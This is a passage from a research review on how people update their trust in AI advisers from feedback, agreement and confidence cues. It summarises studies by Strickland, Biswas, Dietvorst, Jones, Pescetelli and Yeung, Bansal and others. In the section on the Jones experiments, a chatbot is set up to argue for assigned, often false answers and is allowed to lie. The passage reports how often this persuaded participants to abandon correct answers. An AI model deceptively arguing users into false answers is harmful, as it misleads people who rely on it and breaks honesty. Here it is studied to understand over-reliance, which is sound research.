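2. The adviser makes a second error. The estimates are now 75% and 34%. The gap is above the threshold, so the user reports 34%.
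3. The adviser gets the next case right. The estimates are 76% and 57%, and the user is back to reporting 76%.

This user loses little confidence after one error, loses most of it after two in a row, and regains it after one success. Real users are unlikely to follow this path exactly, since the numbers are averages over people who differed a lot. But the example shows that slow learning and sudden drops can come from the same process. Strickland and colleagues found that a delta rule with a single learning rate could not reproduce both. It underestimated the effect of the latest outcome, and raising the learning rate to correct this made it fit the slower changes poorly.

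One rule clearly fit best for 83% of the students. Among these, the Bayesian rule was the best fit for only 0% to 9%, depending on the condition. It fit poorly because it gives the first outcome as much weight as the latest. Discounting old outcomes is sensible when an adviser's accuracy can change, so a poor fit to this rule does not make people irrational. However, the Bayesian rule fit best for only 4% of students even in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75%. The latest outcome was also a poor guide in these experiments. Each block contained a fixed number of errors, so the adviser was slightly more likely to be right after an error than after a success, but students gave higher estimates after a success.

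Many students did not follow the best-fitting rule. Some changed their estimates in occasional large steps, as if waiting until their current estimate was clearly wrong. Others hardly learned at all. In the condition where accuracy temporarily dropped only from 90% to 70%, a model with no learning fit best for 47% of the students the researchers could classify.

The adviser's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so the students could learn how often it was right but not how to predict when it would be right.

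### Half the Bayesian step

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how far people's updates fall short of the Bayesian ones. 240 people used the same simulated AI for three tasks of ten cases each. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each case, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

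To calculate a Bayesian update for each person, the researchers needed to know the weight of that person's first estimate, measured in imagined cases. Before each task, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. A user with an estimate of 80% and a weight of ten should answer 81.8% and 72.7%. The weight can be calculated from the gap between the two answers, which is 1/(weight + 1), or 1/11 in this example.

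Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the Bayesian rule required. The estimated fraction was 0.52 when the researchers used only the most coherent answers to the hypothetical questions, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser criteria. At this rate, the user in the example who sees the AI get 5 of 10 cases right would lower their estimate to 72.5% instead of 65%. Psychologists have long found such conservatism in other tasks where people revise beliefs.

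The result depends on how well the hypothetical questions measure the weight. A Bayesian user whose 80% had the weight of thirty imagined cases would also end at 72.5%, since (24 + 5)/40 is 0.725. If people exaggerate when they imagine how one outcome would change their minds, the calculation underestimates how firm their beliefs are, and their real updates look too small. An error in the measured weight would change the figure of one half but not the direction of the updates.

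In August 2026 the same researchers published a reanalysis, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), which found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after an outcome. Among those that did change, the updates were about 95% as large as the Bayesian ones. The average of one half therefore combines many unchanged estimates with a smaller number that moved about as far as they should, and does not describe a typical update.

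Whether users changed their estimate of the AI depended mostly on how surprising the outcome was. In the fitted model, if a user expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, the odds that they change their estimate are about 2.2 times as high after an error as after a success, assuming the two outcomes differ only in how surprising they are. When users did change their estimate, they moved it by roughly a fifth of the prediction error. For this user, that is a drop of about 15 points after an error or a rise of about 4 points after a success.

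The 95% figure needs caution because it comes from cases selected because the estimate moved. Users may also learn something without changing the number they report. For example, a perfect Bayesian who starts at 80% with a weight of ten and rounds every answer to the nearest ten would report 80% after each of the first three successes and 90% after the fourth. Rounding mostly delays this movement and would not by itself halve it, except where a block of ten cases ends before the delayed change appears.

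Some participants seem to have learned very little. Those who did not change their estimate in any of the thirty cases had as much reason to change it as the others, because the outcomes they saw were just as far from their expectations. At the start of a task, their estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 30.5 for everyone else. By the end, their average error was still 29.5 points, while the others' had fallen to 21.1.

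The way researchers ask for estimates can also lead people to repeat the same answer. According to Strickland and colleagues, an earlier study that found stepwise changes had left the slider at each person's last answer, so repeating that answer took no effort. In the ship experiments, the slider reset to 50% each time, so people had to move it even to give the same answer again.

### Strong reactions to errors

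The best-known evidence for sharp drops comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first made predictions about 15 students and saw the true result after each. The second saw the model's predictions and the true results, the third made their own predictions and also saw the model's and the true results, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students.

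In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen a model's results had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human predictions. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and argue that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, drivers who choose a slow route themselves will usually think little of it, but if a navigation device chose it, they may not want to use the device again.

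These studies compared people who saw 15 outcomes with people who saw none, so they did not test the effect of a single error, though people often cite them as evidence that one error can ruin trust in an algorithm. A prediction of someone's exact rank is almost never perfect, so participants who watched the model saw it miss repeatedly, usually by a small amount. Participants in the other groups knew only that thoughtful analysts had built it. Part of the difference could come from people expecting a lot from the model and then seeing ordinary results. That would explain a fall in confidence, but it would not justify choosing the worse predictor.

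Later studies have had mixed results. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which, after a bad round, people cut the weight they gave an algorithm's advice more sharply than the weight they gave a human expert's. It also lists six studies in which people came to rely on an algorithm more after seeing it do well.

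In one experiment, 88 people played 50 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a human opponent, with advice from an algorithm trained to find patterns in how people play. In each round, players made a first choice, saw the advice, and then kept their choice or changed it. Afterwards they could see whether they had won and whether the other choice would have done better. The advice was only slightly better than the players' own judgment. Always following it would have raised their win rate from 30.8% to 35.2%. When the advice contradicted their first choice, players rejected it about half the time.

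Early errors and early successes both mattered. The more often the advice would have lost in the first 25 rounds, the more often players rejected it afterwards (a correlation of 0.30). For errors in only the first five or ten rounds, the correlations were 0.14 and 0.17, and neither was statistically significant. Winning advice in just the first five rounds was followed by less rejection later (a correlation of −0.29). Gill and colleagues conclude that their players showed both aversion and appreciation. Some of this could be good judgment, since an opponent whom the algorithm predicts well in early rounds may stay predictable.

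The researchers also looked at what players did in the very next round:

| What the player did with the advice | Rejected advice next round after a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rejected it | 55% | 56% | 39% |

After following the advice, players were more likely to reject it next time if they had drawn than if they had won, and most likely if they had lost. After rejecting it, they treated a draw like a win and reconsidered only after a loss. Gill and colleagues interpret this as players judging the algorithm more strictly than themselves. The evidence for this comes from the draws, since players did not react more strongly to losses caused by the algorithm. The difference between a win and a loss was 12 points when they had followed the advice and 16 when they had not.

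Players took into account how the option they had passed up would have turned out, but only after a loss. Those who had followed the advice and lost became more likely to reject later advice mainly when their own first choice would have won.

### Surprise, order and earlier experience

A user can update too little after both errors and successes and still react much more strongly to errors. One reason is that most people start with high expectations of an AI, and under every rule in the example an error then lowers the estimate more than a success raises it. A user who makes only half of each Bayesian update lowers the estimate by 3.6 points after an error and raises it by 0.9 points after a success.

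If expectations are the reason, successes should have the larger effect on people who expect too little. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested something close to this in *Learning to Trust*. Over 50 trials, 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour among moving dots, using only its stated confidence. After each judgment, they saw whether they had been correct. The AI's stated confidence was too high for some participants and too low for others.

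Li and Steyvers fitted a delta rule with separate learning rates for outcomes where the AI was right and where it was wrong. Among other things, the rule tracks baseline trust, a person's tendency to believe the AI whatever its stated confidence. When the AI was overconfident, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after right answers. When it was underconfident, the rates were 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after right answers. These differences are in addition to the effect of surprise, which is already part of the prediction error. They are evidence against a general rule that errors change trust more than right answers do. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, reporting that people's willingness to agree with an AI that helped them try to spot deepfakes changed according to how good they expected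 it to be.

The order of outcomes also matters, especially if researchers ask about trust right after an error. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images that an AI had classified for a military or a social media task. The AI made either no false alarms or one, which came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. With the starting estimate of 80% and a learning rate of 0.1, a user would end at 93% if the error came first and at 85% if it came last. A Bayesian user who gave the starting estimate a weight of ten would end at 87.5% in both cases.

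The results were in the direction the delta rule predicts, but the overall difference was small. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the AI made a severe error on the last image, such as one that could have cost lives, compared with 3.35 when the last error was mild. The differences between individual conditions were significant only for the military task. None of the three rules in the example can explain the effect of severity, because they count every error as a zero. Some participants described regaining trust after an early error, including one who first thought the AI was a bad tool and later found it surprisingly good.

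The effect of a long run of errors is harder to undo. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, who ran two of the three ship experiments, found in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) that after a period of low accuracy, people's estimates stayed low even once the adviser had improved. A low learning rate would produce this. Suppose a user with a learning rate of 0.03 correctly estimates the adviser's accuracy at 95%, and that accuracy then falls to 55% for forty cases. The user's estimate will drop to about 67%. After another forty cases at 95% accuracy, it will recover only to about 87%.

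Users also bring expectations from other tasks. In the experiment with three tasks, Biswas and colleagues found that people who ended one task with an estimate ten points higher started the next about three points higher. They treat this as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over was reasonable, though, because participants knew they were dealing with the same AI and did not know that its accuracy on grammar was no guide to its accuracy on travel plans. Carry-over becomes a problem if the user keeps one general impression of an AI whose accuracy varies widely between tasks. People who trusted automation more in general also started with higher estimates, by about eight points for each additional point on a five-point trust scale.

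### From the estimate to the choice

The studies also measure different things. Biswas and colleagues asked for a number, while Dietvorst and colleagues asked for a choice between two predictors, which a small change in belief can reverse. Suppose the user in the example expects to be right 70% of the time without the AI and initially estimates the AI's accuracy at 80%. After the AI gets 5 of 10 cases right, a Bayesian user lowers that estimate to 65% and chooses to work alone on every future case. A user who updates at half the rate lowers it to 72.5%, only 7.5 points higher, and leaves every case to the AI.

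When people choose case by case, their estimate of the AI is less closely tied to whether they let it answer. In the data from the three tasks, an estimate ten points higher was associated with 17% to 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer. For a user who lets the AI answer half the time, a fall in the estimate from 80% to 65% would reduce that share to about 44%. People who were confident in their own ability also let the AI answer less often. Similarly, Hutchinson and colleagues found that people accepted advice more when they thought the adviser was more reliable than themselves.

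The Rock-Paper-Scissors experiment measured only behaviour, and a player may reject advice after a loss without changing their mind about the algorithm. Many people switch options after losing in this game even without an adviser. If a player's response to advice changes for only one round, the cause could be this habit or an attempt to be unpredictable.

In the ship experiments, a period of low accuracy made people's estimates of the adviser diverge from how often they accepted its advice. Knowing how outcomes changed a user's estimate of the AI is therefore not enough to predict how often that user will follow it.

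Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence faster in algorithms than in humans. The studies that found slow updating cannot test this claim because they did not include a human adviser for comparison. For example, people could lower their estimate by half as much as Bayes' rule implies when an AI errs, and by a quarter as much when a person does. They would then update too slowly in both cases but still judge the AI more harshly.

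## Whether feedback makes people follow good AIs more than bad ones

Learning about an AI from outcomes is useful only if people then follow a good AI more often than a bad one. To test this, researchers give participants AIs of different quality and compare how often each group follows the advice. An early example, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), reports large randomised experiments in which laypeople's reliance on a model depended on the accuracy they had observed.

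The AI in such experiments usually gives only a prediction. Jones and colleagues instead studied chatbots that argue for their answers, and compared users who saw outcomes with users who didn't.

### Four conversations and a test

Participants discussed five questions with an assistant after answering them alone. The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. In the first two experiments, these conversations covered the two right answers and the two wrong answers that the participant had been most confident in. The assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Depending on the group, the assigned answer was right in all four conversations, in two of them or in none. In every group, the assistant agreed with the participant's first answer in two conversations and disagreed in the other two.

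The fifth conversation was the test. The assistant now always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the assistant's answer. The table gives these rates for all four experiments.

| Experiment and adviser | Outcome feedback | Always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
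| 2: chatbot | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: chatbot | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates are comparable only within an experiment or between Experiments 1 and 2, because later experiments used a different kind of final question. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants felt very unsure about the final question, and the assistant's answer was right for about half of them. In Experiment 3, the final question was the one the participant had answered most confidently and correctly, and the assistant was always wrong. In Experiment 4, participants were usually confident, and the adviser was again right about half the time.

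### Results with and without outcomes

In Experiment 1, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Those whose assistant had always been right switched to its final answer 95% of the time, clearly more often than those whose assistant had always been wrong (61%). Students whose assistant had been right half the time fell in between, but their switching rate did not differ significantly from that of either group.

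A rate of 61% seems high for an assistant that has been wrong four times out of four, since participants who expected another error could have kept their own answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that people this unsure would change their answer about 40% of the time by chance, so the assistant still had some influence. But four outcomes are not much evidence. A Bayesian user who starts out expecting 80% accuracy, and gives that expectation the weight of ten past cases, would still expect 57% after four errors. Following such an assistant could therefore be reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing.

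Participants thought less of the always-wrong assistant than their behaviour suggests. They rated its reliability at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. They noticed that it was often wrong but could not tell why, rating honest mistakes (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The switching rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, so an assistant that had been wrong in every earlier conversation was as persuasive as one that had been right in all of them.

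The first two experiments took place at different times, and their participants could have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this problem by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% switched to the wrong final answer if the assistant had always been right before, and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

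Some participants in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" that named an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the final hint if earlier hints had been right, and 6% if those hints had been wrong. Without feedback, the rates were 19% and 16%.

In the main test, a good track record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversations and about five with hints. These effects did not differ significantly, although the effect looks much smaller for hints when measured in percentage points. So people may learn from outcomes about a chatbot much as they learn about any other cue in the lens model. Conversation made the advice more persuasive, but there is little evidence that it helped people learn whether to trust the assistant. A secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, did show a larger effect of the record in conversations,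 but the difference was only just significant.

These results come from short sessions with a chatbot set up to argue for false answers, and the students earned nothing for being right. People with more at stake might follow an assistant's record more closely, with or without feedback.

### How a good record can mislead

In Experiment 3, feedback that confirmed the assistant's good record made people more likely to follow its wrong advice in the final conversation. Participants started that conversation with the right answer, so any switch was a mistake. Among those whose assistant had always been right before, 67% switched if they had seen the outcomes and 38% if they had not. With about 50 people in each group, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

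Feedback had the opposite effect on people with the always-wrong assistant, who made mistakes 21% of the time with feedback and 48% without. Across both assistants, participants followed the wrong final advice an average of 44% of the time with feedback and 43% without. Feedback therefore barely changed overall over-reliance on this question, but shifted it from the bad assistant to the good one.

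Experiment 3 could measure this harm but not the benefit, because the final advice was always wrong. An AI that has been right so far will usually be right more often than one that has been wrong. When a user and an AI disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, so switching to the AI's answer more often raises accuracy if the AI is right in more than half of these disagreements and lowers it if the AI is right in less than half. For most users of a good AI, the extra trust would probably be worth the occasional error.

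It would still leave them exposed to those errors. In Experiment 1, where the final advice could be right or wrong, people with the always-right assistant followed it in 96% of the cases where it was wrong. Their overall rate was 95%, so they followed wrong advice about as often as right advice. They had learned to trust the assistant but not to check each answer. They could not have learned to check from the outcomes, because their assistant had made no errors before the test.

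### Trust that starts high

Most participants followed the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and defer to it only once it had proved reliable. In Experiment 4, 83% of those who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation switched to its answer before they had seen any outcome.

As participants received feedback over the first four conversations of Experiment 1, the switching rate among those who disagreed with the assistant rose from 80% to 95% if the assistant was always right. It fell from 77% to 54% if the assistant was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% if it was always wrong. The researchers conclude that trust in language models starts high and that bad outcomes reduce that trust more than good ones increase it.

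Experiment 4 directly tested whether a good record increases trust. Switching rose from 83% in the first conversation to 90% in the last, but the increase was not significant. This comparison probably underestimates the effect, because the always-right chatbot argued for true answers in the first conversation but for false ones about half the time in the last. When the researchers used first conversations from the half-right group as the baseline, the increase was from 74% to 90% and was significant. In an analysis that used all first conversations and adjusted for whether the answer was true, the increase fell just short of significance.

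There may also have been little room for trust to grow. In Experiment 2, participants were unsure of the answer to the final question, and about nine in ten followed the chatbot without seeing any outcomes, so good outcomes could raise that rate very little. In Experiment 3, participants felt almost certain of their own answer, and far fewer switched to the chatbot's answer without feedback. The rate was 29 points higher with feedback showing a good record. Good outcomes can therefore increase people's trust, but this may only affect their behaviour when they have a strong reason to resist the advice.

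### Comparison with human advisers

Experiment 4 also compared the chatbot, now running on GPT-5, with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all saw outcomes. Some discussed the questions with the chatbot and others with another participant, who was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The researchers called each "an advisor".

A good record increased switching much more for the chatbot than for the human advisers. For the chatbot, 90% of participants switched if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

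Dietvorst and colleagues claim that people lose confidence faster in algorithms than in humans who make the same mistakes. Among participants whose adviser was right half the time, switching fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last for the chatbot, and from 50% to 45% for humans. The chatbot did lose more influence, but it had started with more. Even after its errors, participants followed it about as often as they followed a human who had been right every time.

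The difference probably does not come from participants believing that their adviser was a machine. About half of the participants with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no significant difference to how often they switched.

Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may have undermined their own record by explaining their correct answers badly. When arguing for a true answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One told a participant that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. Someone who hears a poor argument for an answer that turns out to be right may reasonably think the adviser was lucky. Participants noticed that the always-right human advisers had made fewer errors, but did not rate them as more reliable.

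### Agreement as a substitute for accuracy

Many users never find out whether an AI's advice was right, but they can always see whether it agrees with them. If people are right more often than not, an adviser who agrees with them often is also likely to be right often. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, worked out how much agreement reveals. In a two-option task where a person is right with probability *a*, an adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent,

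agreement rate = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time. An adviser with 80% accuracy will agree with them in 62% of cases, and one with 60% accuracy will agree in 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. If the person is right only half the time, every adviser agrees with them in 50% of cases, and agreement can't be used to tell better advisers from worse ones.

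People can learn more about an adviser from agreement if they consider how confident they are in their own answer. If the same person is right 95% of the time when they feel sure, the two advisers will agree with them in 77% and 59% of those cases, a difference of 18 points. Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people without feedback do something like this, changing their opinion of an adviser most when they feel sure of their own answer.

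In three experiments testing the idea, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots. They gave an answer, heard a recorded voice give its opinion, and then answered again. The recordings represented several advisers with fixed characteristics. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

In the first experiment, 46 people each made 500 judgments with advisers who were right 80% or 60% of the time. The more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers, both with feedback and without it. Feedback did not significantly change this difference in influence, although with 23 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

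The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants 80% of the time, because it tended to make the same mistakes they did. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed with them only 60% of the time. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Their answers showed some effect of accuracy, but a larger effect of agreement. With feedback, trust ratings depended mainly on accuracy, but when advisers were equally accurate, participants still put more trust in those that agreed with them more often.

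In the third experiment, all advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but they differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to an adviser who tended to agree when they were already sure. With feedback, they rated this adviser lowest and preferred one who tended to agree when they were right but unsure. The second adviser was more useful, since people who already feel sure gain little from confirmation. Because no adviser was more accurate than the others, the feedback seems to have helped people notice which advice was useful to them.

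Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who learn whom to trust. Half of each group had a bias towards one answer and half towards the other. When the simulated people rarely saw outcomes and the evidence was weak, they came to trust those who shared their bias more than those who didn't, although both halves were equally accurate. When they always saw outcomes, this preference disappeared.

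Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people also judge AIs by how often the AIs agree with them. They had 301 people predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, without showing them any outcomes. The first 20 cases were ones where most people feel confident. On these cases, three AIs were each right 70% of the time, but they matched the majority's answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. Participants then judged ten harder cases where all three AIs gave identical advice.

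When the AI had agreed with people more often, they considered it more accurate and followed it more on the harder cases, whether its advice was right or wrong. Agreement made them rely on the AI more but did not make them better at recognising wrong advice.

In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the AI had been right on 50% or 80% of them. Participants' reliance then depended on this figure, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect. In the dots experiment, agreement still affected trust when people got feedback after every judgment. This may be because Lu and Yin told participants the AI's accuracy as a single number, while Pescetelli and Yeung's participants had to estimate several advisers' accuracy from a long series of tones.

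Agreement may matter less when people feel unsure. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, had 493 people predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with advice from models that were right about 66% of the time. The first 15 cases included ten hard ones, and the researchers arranged for the AI to match the participant's first answer on one, five or nine of these. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much participants relied on the AI in the next 15 cases. Participants were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so by Pescetelli and Yeung's formula, agreement on them was almost no evidence of the AI's accuracy. However, among participants who saw no outcomes, more agreement made people more confident in their own predictions.

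Fogliato and colleagues also showed some participants the outcomes of the first 15 cases. Seeing outcomes had a clearer effect than how often the AI had agreed with participants. In the group where the AI had agreed least, participants who had seen outcomes later gave the same answer as the AI in 66% of cases, compared with 76% for those who had not. The researchers had stopped giving feedback by then, so the difference was not just a reaction to the latest error. It would also be consistent with people expecting too much of the AI at first.

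### Why chatbot users learned so little without outcomes

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people can learn something about an adviser's quality without feedback. In their task, participants estimated the years of historical events, and advisers gave an estimate with a range around it. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested several clues people might have used. A very wide range shows that the adviser is unsure. A date of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution shows that the adviser knows little about the subject. A date close to the truth may remind the participant of something they half knew, which makes the adviser seem competent.

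Participants in Jones and colleagues' study had fewer such clues. They chose between two options, so no answer could be as far off as dating the constitution to 1450. The chatbot could also make a weak answer seem plausible by inventing an explanation or sounding confident.

Agreement could not help participants tell good assistants from bad ones either. The researchers had chosen the first four questions so that participants were right on two and wrong on two, and every assistant agreed with them exactly twice. By the formula, agreement gives no information about an assistant's accuracy when a person is right half the time. Participants also couldn't use their confidence to tell which of their answers were right, because they had felt sure of all four. Users who know more about their questions would learn more from agreement.

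Jones and colleagues' participants also had much less experience with their adviser. They had only four conversations, whereas Pescetelli and Yeung's participants received about 100 pieces of advice from each adviser in the first experiment, and Lu and Yin's saw 20 predictions before the test. Longer use might reveal more, although the switching rates of Jones and colleagues' participants showed no general trend over the four conversations.

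In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, chatbot users who disagreed with the assistant switched 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. The difference was similar in the first conversation, before the assistant had any track record, so people were probably responding to the quality of its arguments. They rejected many false claims on questions they felt sure about, but this did not make them more suspicious of the assistant in the final conversation.

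Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Outcome feedback would have shown them whether it was. Participants may have had some doubts, because they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but these doubts were too weak to change their behaviour in the test.

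Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found a similar pattern over a longer period. They had 131 people classify 216 images with advice from a simulated AI, and they report giving feedback only during practice. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and later returned to 90%. Participants accepted 85.5% of the right advice and 45.2% of the wrong advice, so they could often tell when it was wrong. But their stated trust in the AI dipped only slightly when its accuracy was lowest.

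How often the AI agreed with participants would have been only a weak sign that it was inaccurate. Participants' scores without the AI suggest they were right about 68% of the time. By the formula, a 90% accurate AI would agree with them on about 15 of 24 images, and a 45% accurate AI on about 12. Participants also saw the advice together with each image, so they had no separate first answer to compare it with.

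## Whether feedback teaches people which advice is wrong

A user can learn from outcomes that an AI is right 80% of the time and still not know whether its next answer is right. To reject only the wrong answers, the user needs a visible sign that tends to accompany the AI's errors, such as a blurred image or a low confidence score. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. Outcomes can help people tell the two apart by revealing which signs to look for, but only slowly.

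### How much twenty outcomes reveal

If a user estimates an AI's accuracy from *n* outcomes, the standard error of the estimate is

√(a(1 − a)/n)

where *a* is the true accuracy. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, twenty outcomes give a standard error of about 9 points. If the cases fall into four equally common kinds, the user has only five outcomes for each, and the standard error for one kind is about 18 points. For the difference between two kinds it is about 25 points.

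Large differences in an AI's accuracy can show up in just a few cases. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of clear images and 60% of blurred ones, and the user sees five of each. The AI will do at least as well on the blurred images as on the clear ones only about 14% of the time. If the true figures are 85% and 75%, this happens about half the time, so the user can learn almost nothing about the difference from five outcomes of each kind.

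The user in this example already suspects that blur matters. A user who has to discover the warning sign will also come across false ones. Suppose the AI makes four errors in twenty cases, and half of the cases have a feature unrelated to the errors. There is a 9% chance that all four errors fall either among the cases with the feature or among those without it. With ten such features, the chance that at least one looks like a perfect warning sign is about 60%.

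A sign is also useful only if it should change the user's decision. For example, a user might be right 70% of the time on every kind of case in a two-option task, with errors independent of the AI's. On images where the AI is right 60% of the time, the user alone is right on 28% of images and the AI alone is right on 18%, so the user should keep their own answer when the two disagree. Where the AI is right 75% or 85% of the time, the user should follow it at either rate, so failing to learn the difference between those rates does not make their decisions less accurate.

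### Learning where an AI fails

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, designed a game to test whether people can find signs that an AI's advice is wrong. They call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. Participants had to decide whether each object on a simulated assembly line was defective. They could accept the verdict of an AI called Marvin or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

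Participants saw the result after each object. The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so participants could not do well by judging the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. A perfect learner could work this out from very few errors. If the objects differ only in size, colour and shape, with two possibilities for each, 12 rules combine two features, such as "small and red". If Marvin fails on a small red circle, three of these rules remain possible: small and red, small and circular, or red and circular. If it then fails on a small blue circle, only "small and circular" is left.

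Real participants took longer. Bansal and colleagues describe one worker who learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and began overriding those too. After another mistake on a small red circle, the worker apparently realised that colour did not matter. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

On average, participants' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. They earned less when the errors followed two separate rules instead of one, and generally less when the objects had more features. The effect of features fits the sample-size problem, because more features mean more rules to choose between. Three two-valued features allow 12 two-part rules, while five allow 40.

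Noise made the largest difference. Among participants whose Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule and never elsewhere, the share making the best choice still rose over the rounds. It stayed close to 50% among those whose Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest.

Part of this failure may come from the payments, which gave participants much less incentive to learn the boundary in the version where it was hardest to learn. When Marvin never failed outside the rule, accepting its advice on those objects earned 4 cents each time. When it failed on 15% of them, accepting earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A participant who always pressed "compute" in that version would make the wrong choice on all of these objects but lose an average of only a cent on each.

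The study had no comparison group without feedback, although participants in this game could hardly have improved without seeing outcomes. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, so the averages somewhat overstate how well people did.

What users have learned about when an AI is wrong can also become outdated after an update. In a companion study, Bansal and colleagues report that a more accurate version can make the user and AI together perform worse if it fails on cases where users had learned to trust the old one.

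### Confidence as a warning sign

In Li and Steyvers's moving-dots experiment, the AI's stated confidence gave people a much stronger sign of which advice was wrong. They could not check its answers because both colours had the same number of dots.

When the AI's confidence was high for right answers and low for wrong ones, participants learned quickly. In the first ten cases, they believed 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. In the last ten, they believed 90% and 18%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 24 to 72 percentage points. Participants with an overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers in the early cases, but 19% by the end.

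For another group, the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence went with wrong answers. These participants at first believed 51% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones. By the end, they believed 73% and 35%. But about 44% of the group never learned to judge the AI well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The people who failed mostly stopped using the confidence score instead of treating high confidence as a sign of a wrong answer.

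This is good evidence that people can learn from outcomes which advice is wrong. Everyone received feedback, so there was no comparison group, but nobody could have discovered the reversed scale without feedback. However, the conditions were unusually favourable. An ideal observer could have used the AI's confidence to judge with 97% accuracy whether it was right, and participants had nothing else to attend to. The AI was also wrong in half of the 50 cases, so participants saw about 25 errors. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make two or three errors in 50 cases, giving users far fewer to learn from.

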